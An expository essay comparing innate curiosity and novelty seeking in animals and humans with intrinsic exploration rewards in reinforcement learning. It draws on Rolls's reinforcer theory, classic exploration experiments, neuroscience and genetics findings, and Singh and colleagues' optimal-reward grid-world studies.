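# Innate Curiosity and Novelty Drives Compared with Intrinsic Rewards in Reinforcement Learning

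## Rewards, gene-specified goals and emotion

Curiosity is the tendency to seek out new or puzzling things for their own sake. Animals and people show it when they explore, investigate and play. Psychologists class it under intrinsic motivation, the drive to do something because it is interesting or enjoyable in itself. Engineers have built a counterpart into reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. For example, they add a reward for encountering something new so that the program explores.

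In 1950 the psychologist Harry Harlow and his colleagues gave rhesus monkeys a mechanical puzzle with latches. The monkeys worked at it for many hours and learned to open it without error, although they got no food for doing so. A program learning a video game may likewise spend a long time exploring new rooms without raising its score, because its designer gave it a small reward for every unfamiliar screen. Since we can't inspect a monkey's rewards the way we can read the program's code, the idea that monkeys have a built-in reward for handling puzzles remains a hypothesis that needs evidence.

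### Reward in a learning machine

The computer scientist Andrew Barto, in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* (2012), describes the standard reinforcement learning set-up as a loop. At each time step the learner, or agent, observes the state of its environment and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number, the reward, calculated by a rule called the reward function. The agent's rule for choosing an action in each state is its policy, and it learns by changing this policy to get more reward over time.

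"Over time" matters, because the best action now may pay nothing until later. The agent therefore tries to maximise its expected return, which is usually a sum that gives later rewards less weight:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and γ (gamma) a discount between 0 and 1. A value function estimates the return the agent can expect from each state if it follows its policy. Immediate reward and value can differ greatly. If the only reward is 10, on the third step from here, the immediate reward is 0, but with γ = 0.9 the value of the present state is 0.9² × 10 = 8.1.

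Many learners use such predictions as a stand-in for reward. When an action leads to a state with a higher predicted return, the rise in the prediction itself strengthens the action, and learning need not wait for the final goal. But the predictions have to start somewhere. In a game where the first points come only after a long and exact series of moves, an agent that moves at random may never score, and then it has nothing to predict. This is the usual reason for adding an exploration bonus. The total reward becomes

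r = r_extrinsic + β · r_intrinsic

where the extrinsic part comes from the task (points, in a game), the intrinsic part from the agent's own experience (how new the screen is to it), and β (beta) is a number that the designer picks. Suppose the game gives 10 points for a key and the program earns an intrinsic reward of 1 for a screen it has never seen. With β = 1, a key is worth ten new screens. With β = 20, a single new screen is worth two keys, and the program may well neglect the game to go sightseeing.

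Psychologists usually call an activity extrinsically motivated if a person does it for a prize, a high grade or a salary, and intrinsically motivated if they do it for its own sake. In machine learning, extrinsic reward comes from success at a task, while intrinsic reward comes from the agent's own experience or knowledge. Neither distinction is as sharp as it looks. Barto calls a formal distinction elusive, and according to one evolutionary argument, the difference is a matter of degree.

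Textbook diagrams of reinforcement learning show reward coming from the environment. Barto points out that this can include reward produced inside an animal or robot, because the "agent" in the diagram is only the part that learns from reward. Everything else counts as environment, including the rest of the animal's brain. When an animal encounters food, for example, its nervous system produces the reward signal. The mathematics of reinforcement learning allows any bounded rule that turns states into numbers to serve as the source of reward, so a curious agent does not need a second learning mechanism. Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed rewards for curiosity in 1991, stressed that the mechanism for ordinary goal-directed learning would also work for curiosity and boredom.

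### Primary and secondary reinforcers

The same openness leaves a gap when applied to animals, because it doesn't explain where their reward signals come from. In the older vocabulary of animal learning, a reinforcer is a stimulus or event that changes how likely an animal is to repeat the action that brought it about. Primary reinforcers work without having to be learned. An animal escapes from pain the first time it feels it, and a sweet taste acts as a reward on the first lick. Secondary reinforcers work by association. If the sight of a food regularly comes before its flavour, an animal will soon work for the sight alone. Barto notes that a secondary reinforcer loses its effect unless the primary one follows it often enough. The predicted return in a learning program imitates secondary reinforcement.

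It is easy to mistake a secondary reinforcer for a primary one. Rolls (2016), in *Motivation Explained*, gives the example of an animal that lacks a particular vitamin. The animal may learn to prefer the flavour of a food that contains the vitamin only after eating it and getting better, rather than having an evolved taste for it, and may pass the food over at first. Exploration might work in the same way, with animals learning to like new places because they have often found food in them. Harlow's monkey experiment does not settle the matter on its own, since the monkeys could have learned from experiences before the puzzle.

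### Emotions as states that reinforcers produce

The neuroscientist Edmund Rolls bases his theory of emotion on primary reinforcers. Rolls (2023), in *Emotion, motivation, decision-making, the orbitofrontal cortex, anterior cingulate cortex, and the amygdala*, defines emotions as states that rewards and punishers elicit when they arrive, stop or fail to arrive, and that have particular functions, above all in learning which actions to take. A reward is anything an animal will work for, and a punisher is anything it will escape from or avoid. The kind of emotion depends on what happens to the reinforcer. A pleasant touch produces happiness, and the sound of a rapidly approaching bus produces fear. If an expected reward does not come, the animal feels frustration or anger if it can do something about it, and sadness if it cannot. It feels relief when a punisher ends or does not arrive.

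Emotions also depend on the particular reinforcer. Going without ice cream feels different from going without a pleasant touch, and Rolls thinks each primary reinforcer produces its own set of emotional states. He estimates that there are around 100 primary reinforcers, each specified by different genes. Emotions vary further with the reinforcer's intensity and learned associations, and when a stimulus is both rewarding and punishing, it can produce conflict or guilt.

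On this account, motivation and emotion share the same goals but differ in timing. Rolls (2025) illustrates this with a gamble on fruit juice in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*. If there is a 0.5 probability of receiving juice with a value of 1, the motivational state before the outcome has a value of 0.5. After the outcome, the emotional state has a value of 1 if the juice came and 0 if it did not.

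Rolls counts a response to a good or bad stimulus as an emotion only if the stimulus is a goal. His test is whether the animal will perform an arbitrary action to get it. A rat that can learn either to raise or to lower its tail for food passes, because no fixed link between food and movement explains what it does. A single cell that moves towards light fails, as does a dog that salivates at a bell. Rolls also holds that little emotion accompanies automatic behaviour such as habits. After enough practice, an animal may keep making a response even when it has eaten its fill of the food the response used to earn.

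The evolutionary half of the theory explains why brains should work with goals. Genes have less to specify if they make certain outcomes rewarding and leave the actions to learning. Rolls (2014), in *Emotion and decision-making explained*, argues that encoding a fixed response to each important stimulus, such as a chicken's pecking at small grains, would take more genetic information, with more room for error, and would leave behaviour rigid when the environment changed. An animal that finds sweetness rewarding can learn to climb for it, dig for it or, if human, buy it in a shop, without genes that encode any of these actions. Natural selection must also set the strengths of the different rewards so that each one gets the animal's attention some of the time, which is a larger version of the problem a designer faces when adjusting β.

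### What Rolls lists under curiosity

Rolls lists primary reinforcers in a table, grouped under taste, smell, touch, sight, hearing, reproduction and "other". The entries closest to curiosity are all under "other". The wording is the same in his 2016 and 2023 versions.

| Entry | Status | Adaptive reason that Rolls gives |
|---|---|---|
| Novel stimuli | Rewards | They encourage animals to investigate the full possibilities of the "multidimensional space" in which their genes operate |
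| Control over actions | Reward | None |
| Play | Reward | None |
| Solving an intellectual problem | Reward | Practice in it "might be adaptive" |
| Danger, stimulation, excitement | Reward if not too extreme | "adaptive because of practice?" |
| Mindreading | Reward | Practice in reading others' minds, which might be adaptive |

Rolls lists sweet taste as a reward "in energy deficiency", a need that a taste for sugar would help meet. His entries in the table above are much more tentative. He gives no reason for two of them and suggests practice as the reason for three, each time with a "might" or a question mark. Novelty has the only reason that does not rest on practice. Rolls argues that animals should find "somewhat novel stimuli" rewarding because they will then explore new parts of the environment, where their genes might do better than the genes of others. He also reports that some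 neurons in the primate orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that represents reward value, respond to novel stimuli. This is weaker evidence that novelty is rewarding than an animal working for novelty would be, since a brain can register that something is new without valuing it.

The list is also tentative. Rolls offers it as what may be primary reinforcers "in at least some species" and allows that some entries may be secondary. Removing novelty or play from the list would not undermine his theory, because its definition of emotion doesn't depend on them. But whether they belong there matters a great deal to anyone who wants to use the theory to explain curiosity.

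*Computational Foundations of Natural Intelligence* restricts "primary rewards" to those necessary for the survival of an individual and its offspring, and treats intrinsic rewards as a separate class that is also unlearned. Rolls uses the term more broadly, for anything that rewards without prior learning, so a reward can be both primary and intrinsic. The rest of the discussion follows Rolls's usage.

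### Why curiosity is a hard case

Most of Rolls's primary reinforcers are kinds of stimulus. Genes can build a receptor that responds to sugar, whose chemistry stays the same however often an animal tastes it. They cannot build a similar receptor for novelty, because novel things have no physical property in common. Whether something is novel depends on what a particular animal has already encountered, so a red ball can be novel to a monkey on Monday and familiar by Friday, even though the ball has not changed.

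In a 1957 experiment that Barto recounts, William Dember, Robert Earl and Noel Paradise put rats one at a time into a runway shaped like a figure eight. One loop had horizontal stripes on its walls, which look much the same to a moving rat, and the other had vertical stripes, which give a changing pattern. Rats that at first preferred the horizontal loop later spent most of their time in the vertical one, while rats that first preferred the vertical loop rarely switched. A second version paired horizontal stripes with plain walls, and preference moved towards the stripes, now the more complex option, so the direction of the stripes was not the cause. Dember and Earl concluded that experience makes an unchanged stimulus simpler for the animal, which then comes to prefer something a little more complex.

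Other rewards also depend on the state of the animal. Sugar is more rewarding to a hungry rat, and an animal that has eaten its fill of one food loses interest in it while other foods still attract it, an effect that Rolls calls sensory-specific satiety. The theory therefore has room for rewards that vary with recent history. But hunger and satiety change the value of sugar without changing what counts as sugar, whereas an animal's history determines which stimuli count as novel. For genes to specify novelty as a goal, they would have to build a comparison between the present stimulus and a memory of past ones, or between what happens and what the animal predicted. "Control over actions" has a similar form, since it concerns the link between what an animal does and what then happens, whatever that may be.

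The hypothesis that genes make novelty rewarding is incomplete until someone specifies what the nervous system compares with what. An animal might value things it has rarely met, events it failed to predict, or situations in which its predictions are improving, and these preferences can lead to different behavior. Designers of curious programs must choose among them because a program needs a formula. Their formulas are exact versions of the hypotheses that a theory like Rolls's requires, so when a formula makes a program behave absurdly, that is a reason to doubt that evolution produced the same one.

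If novelty is a primary reinforcer, Rolls's scheme implies that it produces a range of emotional states, such as pleasure at a discovery and frustration when an expected discovery fails to appear. If emotions are simply the states that such reinforcers produce, a program that will take any available action to reach an unseen screen seems to be a candidate for having them too, unless the definition leaves out something that emotion needs.

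Do animals find novelty and exploration rewarding without training, and if so, why would natural selection have favoured that? Which quantity does a curious animal or program pursue, and how does each candidate quantity behave when the most novel thing around is random noise? Are people any better at turning away from noise? Do control and play need their own rewards, or does a reward for novelty explain them? How much food, safety or score should an agent give up to explore? Does a reward for curiosity bring a machine any closer to having emotions?

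## Evidence that novelty and exploration are rewarding without training

To show that novelty is a gene-specified goal, an experiment must do more than record that an animal explores. The animal must perform an arbitrary action to reach something new, as Rolls's test for a goal requires, without having learned that new things lead to food or safety. It must also be working for the novelty itself, and not for more light, more room or a way out of a small box. Few experiments meet all these conditions.

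### Hull's drive theory

In the 1940s the psychologist Clark Hull proposed that all behaviour serves bodily needs, directly or indirectly. As Barto summarises the theory, a deficit in the body produces a primary drive such as hunger or thirst. The drive makes the animal active, and whatever reduces the drive strengthens the behaviour that came before it. A hungry rat that turns left and finds food becomes less hungry and more likely to turn left again. Hull adapted the idea from homeostasis, the body's process of keeping variables such as temperature within safe limits. In his theory, animals come to want other things through secondary reinforcement.

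Exploration doesn't correct any obvious bodily deficit, so a follower of Hull would suppose that animals learn to like it because it has led them to food, water or a warm nest. If so, exploration should appear only after such experience and fade when it stops leading to anything the animal needs.

The psychologist Judson Brown, in *The Motivation of Behavior* (1961), sympathised with Hull but saw a difficulty in applying Hull's later theory to new objects. In that theory, an animal that has often eaten in a place starts to make small eating responses when it sees the place again, and these raise its drive before it reaches the food. An animal can't have learned such responses to an object it has never met, but it might mistake the object for something it knows. Brown's example is a wooden block in a rat's maze, which looks rather like the rectangular, wood-coloured pellets that laboratory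 rats eat. A rat that goes over to sniff the block may simply be looking for food.

### Animals that work to see something new

Some results that are hard to reconcile with the learned account predate Hull's theory. *Reinforcing Properties of Arousal* (Glickman, 1958) describes a 1918 experiment in which Karl Lashley ran 49 hungry rats through a simple maze with one blind alley. On the first run, 25 rats turned correctly and found food. On the next run, only eight of those 25 made the same turn, while the other 17 went to the side they had not yet seen. If food simply strengthened the turn that led to it, most of the 25 should have repeated it. In a later experiment with four routes to food, 43 per cent of the rats used all four, compared with the 9 per cent expected from four random choices.

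Rats also alternated when they were full and the maze contained no food. Kay Montgomery and Murray Glanzer asked whether rats vary their movements or the places they visit. They started each rat from opposite ends of a cross-shaped maze on successive runs, so that it could reach the less recently visited arm only by making the same turn twice. The rats repeated the turn, so they were evidently varying the places they visited rather than their movements.

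Choosing a new arm does not show that an animal will work for novelty. Montgomery came closer to showing this in 1954, when he trained rats in a Y-shaped maze with one arm that opened onto a large box full of wooden blocks. The rats learned to choose that arm, and in a follow-up experiment they learned to tell black from white for the same reward. Mice, rats and monkeys also learned to press a bar that only produced a burst of light.

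Monkeys worked for even smaller rewards. In 1953 Robert Butler, who worked in Harlow's laboratory, put rhesus monkeys one at a time into a dimly lit box with opaque walls and two small doors, one yellow and one blue. The blue door was always unlocked, and a monkey that pushed it could look out at the laboratory for about 30 seconds. The monkeys learned to push the blue door and ignore the yellow one. In a later experiment by Butler and Harlow, most monkeys kept this up for many hours without slowing down. The encyclopedia article *Stimulation Drives* describes an experiment with sound, in which isolated monkeys had two levers, one of which let them hear 12 seconds of noise from their colony's room. They preferred that lever, and they switched when the experimenters moved the sound to the other one.

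According to a textbook caption in Macmillan's *Brain Maintenance*, which draws on Butler and Harlow's 1954 work, the sight of a toy train was a strong incentive for a monkey at the door, and the sight of a bowl of fruit was a weaker one. This is hard to explain if monkeys like looking around because it has led to food, since the fruit should then have been the stronger incentive.

Harlow's puzzle experiments also suggest that exploration is rewarding without training. Glickman reports that depriving the monkeys of food seemed to interfere with their learning to open the latches, although a hungry animal should work harder at anything it has learned to associate with eating. Harlow and Gerald McClearn later found that monkeys would learn to distinguish objects when the reward was a puzzle to take apart.

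Barto reports that, under certain conditions, rats will endure the pain of crossing an electrified grid to explore new spaces, but this is one of the most weakly supported findings in the literature. The early evidence is a 1930 experiment in which Henry Nissen placed a grid between rats and a complex maze and observed whether they would cross. Glickman found the results highly suggestive but statistically insignificant. The experiment can't show how much pain a rat will accept for novelty. The experiments in which rats learned a maze and monkeys learned which door to push are better evidence for an unlearned reward.

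### What else the animals may have wanted

Brown suspected that being alone in a dark box made Butler's monkeys anxious, and that they may have pushed the door for relief because seeing other monkeys and a familiar room calmed them. He pointed out that monkeys would not learn to open a door to see a large dog or to hear recordings of other monkeys in distress. But curiosity could also explain those refusals, since fear can suppress curiosity. Relief from confinement also doesn't explain why a toy train was a better reward than fruit, since the door opened equally wide for both.

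Brown's doubts about the rats are more serious. Montgomery's reward was a large box, so a rat that chose it got more space and a chance to run as well as something new. Other experimenters had shown that running is itself rewarding, since rats would press a bar to use an activity wheel. In 1957, Robert Chapman and Nissim Levy kept the amount of space equal and still found that novelty acted as a reward, although the effect disappeared in hungry animals.

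The animals may have been tired of what they had already seen. Butler found in 1957 that monkeys pushed the door more often the longer they had gone without anything to look at, much as a monkey eats more after a fast. Glanzer thought that rats tire of a stimulus, while Montgomery thought that they are drawn to new ones, and Glickman could find no clear way to separate the two explanations. The difference matters less here, because genes would also have to specify an unlearned dislike of the familiar, and it would need the same comparison between the present stimulus and the animal's past.

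Brown argued that explaining behaviour by an "exploratory drive" is circular. If an animal approaches a strange object, the psychologist credits it with curiosity, and if it backs away, with fear, so the only evidence for the drive is the behaviour it is supposed to explain. Harlow's claim that the sight of the laboratory aroused the monkeys' drive to explore also can't explain why a monkey pushed the door, because it couldn't see the laboratory until the door was open. A reinforcement learner avoids this problem because it pushes when earlier pushes have led to reward, with no need for special arousal beforehand.

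Curiosity fit the concept of a drive poorly in other ways too. Robert White argued in 1959 that exploration does not correct a deficit in the body's tissues and, unlike a meal, has no clear end. Animals also seem to welcome an increase in curiosity, whereas Hull's theory holds that reducing a drive is rewarding. If a low exploratory drive is boredom, the theory implies that animals should find it rewarding to become bored. White's objections are reasons not to call curiosity a drive in Hull's sense, but they do not settle whether novelty is a reward.

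### Berlyne's argument

The psychologist Daniel Berlyne made the best-known case that curiosity is unlearned, and Barto describes its two main arguments. Children explore very soon after birth, when they have had little chance to learn that exploring brings food or comfort. The opportunity to explore also keeps motivating behavior even if no primary reward ever follows, unlike a secondary reinforcer.

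The early appearance of exploration suggests that its appeal is unlearned, as does infants' preference for looking at new patterns. But even newborns have some experience of feeding, so early appearance doesn't rule out learning, and an unlearned preference can first appear after birth. Brown cites experiments by Wally Welker in which young chimpanzees neither looked at nor approached new objects until they had been around them for a long time. Fear could have hidden an interest that was there from the start. In some experiments, exploration rises over repeated exposures and then falls, as expected if fear wears off before novelty does.

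The argument from extinction, the fading of a response that no longer brings reward, is harder to make because interest in any one novel thing does fade. Glickman found the evidence on how it fades inconsistent. Some animals lost interest during a session but fully regained it by the next, some lost interest both within and between sessions, and others, including monkeys at Butler's door, showed no decline. A few explored more as time went on. Montgomery's maze experiments alone produced three different patterns.

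Brown noticed that curiosity and the expectation of food change in opposite ways. The expectation of food grows stronger with repeated meals and weakens when the food stops coming. Curiosity about an object weakens while the object is still present, because exposure to the reward itself reduces the animal's interest, and a different object restores it. This is how an animal should behave if it values novelty, and it is the opposite of what happens with an ordinary secondary reinforcer.

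A follower of Hull could reply that the animal has learned a general rule that new things lead to rewards, and applies it to each object until the object becomes familiar. Laboratory life would maintain this rule, since the people a monkey sees when it looks out of its box are often the people who feed it. The cleanest test would be to rear animals so that nothing new ever came with food, warmth or relief, and then see whether they would still work for novelty. Short of that, the most direct evidence comes from Arlo Myers and Neal Miller, who in 1954 looked for a drive that rats had learned through hunger and didn't find one. Their rats still learned to touch a door that let them into the other half of a box.

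The learned account therefore works only if many species learn a general rule early and keep it through long periods without reward. An unlearned reward explains the same facts more simply, so it is the better hypothesis, though these experiments don't prove it. Animals may also start with a liking for novelty and learn to like it more.

### Whether information is valued only for its use

Even an unlearned interest in new things might come from calculating the value of information, without novelty itself being rewarding. Suppose one option always pays 50 pence, and an untried one is equally likely to pay £1 every time or nothing every time. With ten choices left, sticking to the known option earns £5. Trying the new one first earns 50 pence on average. Over the remaining nine choices, the chooser is then equally likely to earn £9 by staying with the new option or £4.50 by returning to the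 known one, so the expected total is £7.25. The information is therefore worth £2.25, but it would be worth nothing with only one choice left.

To separate the two explanations, an experimenter has to make something new without making it more informative. In *Striatal Activity Underlies Novelty-Based Choice in Humans*, Wittmann, Daw and colleagues (2008) scanned the brains of 15 adults while they chose repeatedly among four landscape photographs. Each photograph paid £1 with a fixed probability, about one in three on average, that participants could discover only by choosing it. On one trial in five, another photograph replaced one of the four. Participants had seen half of the photographs eight times each before the scan, without learning what any of them paid. The payoff of an unfamiliar photograph was therefore no more uncertain than that of a familiar one, and no higher on average.

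People still favoured the unfamiliar ones. The researchers fitted each person's choices with a learning model in which every photograph has a value Q, and people tend to pick the photograph with the highest value. After each choice the value changes by

Q ← Q + ν(r − Q)

where r is the money received (1 or 0 pounds), ν (nu) is the speed of learning, and r − Q is the prediction error, the gap between the money received and the money expected. The model fitted better if new and familiar photographs started with different values. On average people behaved as if an unfamiliar photograph were worth 41 pence at first sight and a familiar one 37, a novelty bonus of about 4 pence. Individuals varied a great deal, from a penalty of 17 per cent of the familiar photograph's value to a bonus of 53 per cent.

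The bonus also changes the prediction error. If an unfamiliar photograph brings no reward, the error is −0.41, compared with −0.37 for a familiar one. Activity in the ventral striatum, a deep brain region involved in learning from reward, followed both the ordinary prediction error and the extra part from the bonus. People whose choices showed a larger bonus also had a stronger bonus signal there and in the midbrain, although a correlation across 15 people is weak evidence about individual differences. Wittmann and colleagues add that a scan can't establish cause, so the striatum might reflect a preference that some other region produces.

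The result counts against the idea that people explore only after estimating what information is worth, since that estimate would have been the same for both kinds of photograph. Wittmann and colleagues think that people use unfamiliarity as an easy substitute for uncertainty. The two usually go together in ordinary life, though a manufacturer can exploit the shortcut by repackaging an old product. The experiment shows that the adult brain treats novelty somewhat like money. But adults have had a lifetime to learn this shortcut, so the experiment can't show whether the response is present from birth.

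Monkeys will also choose information that they can't use to change what happens. In *Midbrain Dopamine Neurons Signal Preference for Advance Information about Upcoming Rewards* (Ethan Bromberg-Martin and Okihide Hikosaka, 2009), thirsty monkeys chose between two targets. If they chose one target, they saw a symbol that showed whether a large or a small drink was coming. If they chose the other, they saw a symbol that gave no information about the drink's size. The drink arrived a few seconds later either way, and the choice had no effect on its size. The monkeys came to strongly prefer the informative target, and the dopamine neurons that responded to the prospect of more water also responded to the prospect of learning the drink's size in advance.

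Secondary reinforcement doesn't simply explain this preference. If the large drink is worth 1 and the small one 0, the symbol that signals the large drink has a predicted value of 1 and the symbol that signals the small drink has a predicted value of 0. Their average is 0.5, the same as the value of the uninformative symbol, so an ordinary reward-predicting learner should be indifferent. Something else must make the information valuable. The information could still have a hidden use, such as helping the monkey prepare to drink. Because the symbols were thoroughly familiar, the experiment is evidence that resolving uncertainty about water is rewarding, but not that novelty is.

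### More than one circuit

Novelty seeking does not depend on dopamine alone. Takaya Ogasawara and colleagues (2022), in *A primate temporal cortex–zona incerta pathway for novelty seeking*, studied monkeys that looked at a familiar object to make a new one appear, even though the new object earned them no juice or other reward. Many neurons in the zona incerta, a small region beneath the thalamus, became active before the monkey shifted its gaze to bring up a new object. When the researchers temporarily shut the region down, the monkeys sought novelty less. Predictions of novelty came largely from a part of the temporal cortex that is important for recognising and remembering objects, and is therefore a plausible place for the brain to compare the present with the past.

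Many of the dopamine neurons usually associated with reward did not appear to control this behaviour. This differs from Wittmann and colleagues' preferred explanation for their novelty bonus, although their participants were choosing pictures for money. *A cell type-specific cortico-subcortical brain circuit for investigatory and novelty-seeking behavior* (Mehran Ahmadlou and colleagues, 2021) found that, in mice, inhibitory neurons in the middle part of the zona incerta are essential for deciding to investigate an object or another mouse. Their input came from the prefrontal cortex.

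These interventions are stronger evidence than a brain scan because they change behaviour, and they show that the zona incerta helps produce novelty seeking in two distantly related mammals. It may not be the brain's only curiosity circuit, since the two teams traced different cortical inputs to it and other kinds of information seeking involve dopamine. Finding a circuit also doesn't show that the goal is unlearned, because learned goals depend on circuits too.

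### Genes and differences in novelty seeking

Genetic studies mostly examine why some people seek novelty more than others, which is a separate question from why people seek it at all. Genes give nearly everyone two legs, for example, but they explain few of the differences in how many legs people have, because most of those differences come from accidents. Similarly, a liking for novelty could be entirely unlearned and show no heritability, or it could be learned and still be highly heritable if genetic differences made some people learn it faster than others.

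Personality traits are moderately heritable, with Karin Verweij and colleagues (2010) attributing 30 to 60 per cent of their variation to genes in *A genome-wide association study of Cloninger's temperament scales*. Those scales include a questionnaire measure called novelty seeking, which Wittmann and colleagues also gave to their participants. Its questions cover impulsiveness and extravagance as well as exploration, so a high score may have little to do with how curious a person is.

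A gene called DRD4 once seemed to explain part of the variation in novelty seeking between people. It encodes a dopamine receptor, and one stretch of it repeats a different number of times in different people. In 1996 two teams, led by Richard Ebstein and Jonathan Benjamin, reported that people with a longer version scored higher on novelty seeking. Later attempts to replicate the finding gave mixed results. Marcus Munafò and colleagues (2008) pooled the studies in *Association of the dopamine D4 receptor (DRD4) gene and approach-related personality traits* and found no reliable association between the length of the repeat and novelty seeking. They did find an association with a different variant in the same gene, but estimated that this association, if genuine, would explain at most about 3 per cent of the variation.

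Genome-wide searches have not revived the idea of a curiosity gene. Verweij and colleagues examined more than a million genetic markers in 5,117 people and found none significantly linked to novelty seeking, although their sample gave them a good chance of detecting a marker that explained even 1 per cent of the variation. A much larger study by Richard Karlsson Linnér and colleagues (2019) examined a related trait, willingness to take risks, in over a million people. It found 99 regions of the genome linked to the trait, each with a tiny effect, and the genes that earlier researchers had proposed did not stand out. Willingness to take risks differs from curiosity, since a person can be both cautious and inquisitive, but this pattern of many small genetic effects is typical of human personality.

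Rolls's proposal that different genes specify each primary reinforcer is consistent with these results if very many genes help build the nervous system that makes novelty rewarding and if most of those genes also have other functions.

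## Why selection can favour a reward for exploring

A monkey that spends an afternoon on a puzzle loses time it could have spent looking for food. If its liking for puzzles is unlearned, that liking must have benefited its ancestors enough to make up for the lost time. Barto quotes the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels, who raised the general problem in 2006 by asking why people want anything other than successful descendants if evolutionary success consists of having them.

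Selection can favour rewards for things other than descendants partly because descendants arrive too late and too rarely for an animal to learn from them. An animal rewarded only by the birth of offspring would have as little to learn from as the program that never scores a point in its game. Samuelson and Swinkels argued that an agent that fully understood its world would do best to value only the number of its descendants, while an agent without that understanding does better if it also values intermediate things such as eating and sex. Exploring is further removed from descendants than either, so explaining why selection would favour a reward for it takes a more exact argument.

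### The optimal reward framework

In 2010 Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, turned the economists' question into one that a computer can answer. They separated two things that reinforcement learning usually treats as one. A fitness function scores a whole life from outside, for example by counting children. A reward function supplies the numbers from which the agent learns while it lives. The best reward function is the one that maximises the expected fitness of a learner that uses it, across a distribution of environments:

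r* = argmax_r 𝔼_{M∼P} 𝔼_{h∼⟨A(r), M⟩} [F(h)]

Here A(r) is the learner A with reward function r, M is an environment drawn from the distribution P, h is everything that happens in one life, and F(h) is the fitness of that life. To find r*, one would give the learner each candidate reward function in turn, let it live many lives in many environments, and keep the candidate with the highest average fitness.

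The candidate reward functions include one that rewards fitness itself, such as by giving 1 for each birth and 0 for everything else. The best candidate is therefore at least as good as this one by definition. It could be better because a reward function also has to guide learning, and a reward for births, though aimed at the right outcome, gives an animal almost no guidance on an ordinary day.

The framework has an outer search, which represents evolution and can pick up only what stays the same across environments, and an inner search, in which the learner picks up what holds within its own lifetime. For example, Barto expects evolution to attach reward to the kind of place where food tends to be, and not to a particular spot, unless that spot has provided food for many generations.

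### A reward for opening boxes

The first experiment takes place on a six-by-six grid, divided into four rooms by walls with gaps. Two of the four corners contain a box. The boxes stay in place during an agent's life but can move between lives, so there are six possible environments. A closed box contains food. When the agent opens it, the box stays half-open for one time step, and the agent must eat during that step or the food escapes. An open box closes again with a probability of 0.1 at each step. Each meal adds one to the agent's fitness and leaves the agent full for one step.

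The agent keeps a table with a value for every action in every state and updates them as it receives rewards. Singh and colleagues tested about 54,000 reward functions on this agent. Each assigned numbers between −1 and 1 to combinations of hunger and the state of the boxes, and none could depend on the agent's location.

In one condition food was available throughout a life of 10,000 steps. In the other, the agent lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes stayed empty for the first half, so nothing it did in that time could raise its fitness. The best reward function in this second condition gave the agent 0.5 for being full with both boxes open and 0.3 for being full with one open. Being hungry cost 0.05 per step, except at the moment when a box was half-open, when it cost only 0.01. Opening a box never earned a positive reward, but it made hunger cheaper by 0.04 for one step, and a learner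 responds to such differences. (With food available throughout, the best function did give a positive reward for a half-open box, of 0.1 or 0.2.)

The best reward based on fitness alone gave 0.5 for being full and −0.01 for being hungry. An agent with this reward loses 0.01 per step during the foodless half of its life, whatever it does. With the experiment's discount of γ = 0.99, the value of every action approaches −0.01/(1 − 0.99) = −1, so the agent learns nothing that favours the boxes. The agent with the best reward function overall spends the same 10,000 steps learning to reach the boxes and open them, so once food appears, it only has to learn to eat.

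The fitness reward was a fairly strong baseline because its small penalty for hunger encourages exploration by making an untried action, whose value starts near zero, look better than anything the agent has already tried. Without the penalty, the fitness reward did far worse than the best reward. Even with it, the agent mostly stayed beside one box and waited for it to close, while the agent with the best reward moved back and forth between the boxes and ate from both. Agents with some other reward functions kept the boxes open even more of the time, but they spent their time opening boxes instead of eating.

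### A reward for what the agent has not done lately

The second experiment uses a smaller world of three dead-end corridors, each three squares long, with a worm at the end of one. When the agent eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors, and the agent can see it only from the same square. Fitness is the number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps.

This agent plans by counting how often each action in each situation led to each outcome, treating the proportions as probabilities, and working out the best course of action from them. But a "situation" includes only what the agent perceives at that moment, so its plans can't take account of where it has just looked.

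| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on actions not tried recently | Mean number of worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness only | 1 | 0 | 1.09 |
| None (random action) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

An agent rewarded only for eating worms eats about one in its lifetime. Suppose it finds the first worm at the end of the top corridor. It has stepped onto that square once and found a worm, so it estimates the chance of finding one there as one in one. It steps away and back, finds nothing, and lowers its estimate to one in two, then one in three. After 99 failures the estimate is one in a hundred, which is still higher than its estimate of zero for the other corridors, where it has never found a worm. But no worm can return to the top corridor until the agent has eaten one somewhere else. Singh and colleagues say the agent's model "hallucinates" food. Random action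 does better because it doesn't keep the agent in one corridor.

The best reward function adds a payment for any action that the agent has not recently taken in its present state:

φ = 1 − 1/c

where c is the number of steps since it last did so. An action repeated after two steps earns 0.5 and one repeated after 100 steps earns 0.99, before weighting. Shuttling between two squares therefore pays badly, and the agent moves on to sweep the corridors in turn. A meal is worth only about a seventh as much as a thoroughly neglected action, but without that seventh the agent would not bother to eat a worm it was standing on.

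### Whether the reward makes up for a limited agent

Singh and colleagues concluded that a major function of intrinsic reward is to compensate for an agent's limitations. If they are right, the benefit should shrink as the agent becomes more capable. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tested this in the same corridors, but let the agent see the worm from anywhere and limited how many steps ahead it could plan. At a depth of eight or more, which was enough for any situation, adding a reward for neglected actions brought no improvement over a reward for worms alone. At a depth of zero, the agent acted at random whatever its reward. At depths in between, the added reward helped a great deal, and at some of them it helped at least as much as planning two more steps ahead.

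Better memory also reduces the need for a reward for exploring. With the worm hidden again, Sorg and colleagues added an agent that kept track of which corridor ends it had checked since its last meal. It ate 0.115 worms per step, compared with 0.075 for the agent without this memory but with the best reward, and 0.006 for an agent acting at random.

These results support the first conclusion well, at least for small worlds. They also fit Wittmann and colleagues' view of unfamiliarity as a shortcut, because a weak planner that is rewarded for exploring does not need to calculate the value of information.

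However, the reward that helps depends on the agent's limitation, and it may not resemble curiosity. In another of Sorg and colleagues' worlds, the agent's sensor could not distinguish between two squares inside a dark room. An agent rewarded only for eating worms kept entering and leaving on the same side, predicting that it would come out on the other. The best reward function penalised places where the agent's predictions stayed wrong and slightly rewarded actions it had rarely tried. With this reward, the agent learned to take the long way round and ate 0.0895 worms per step, compared with 0.0138 when rewarded only for worms.

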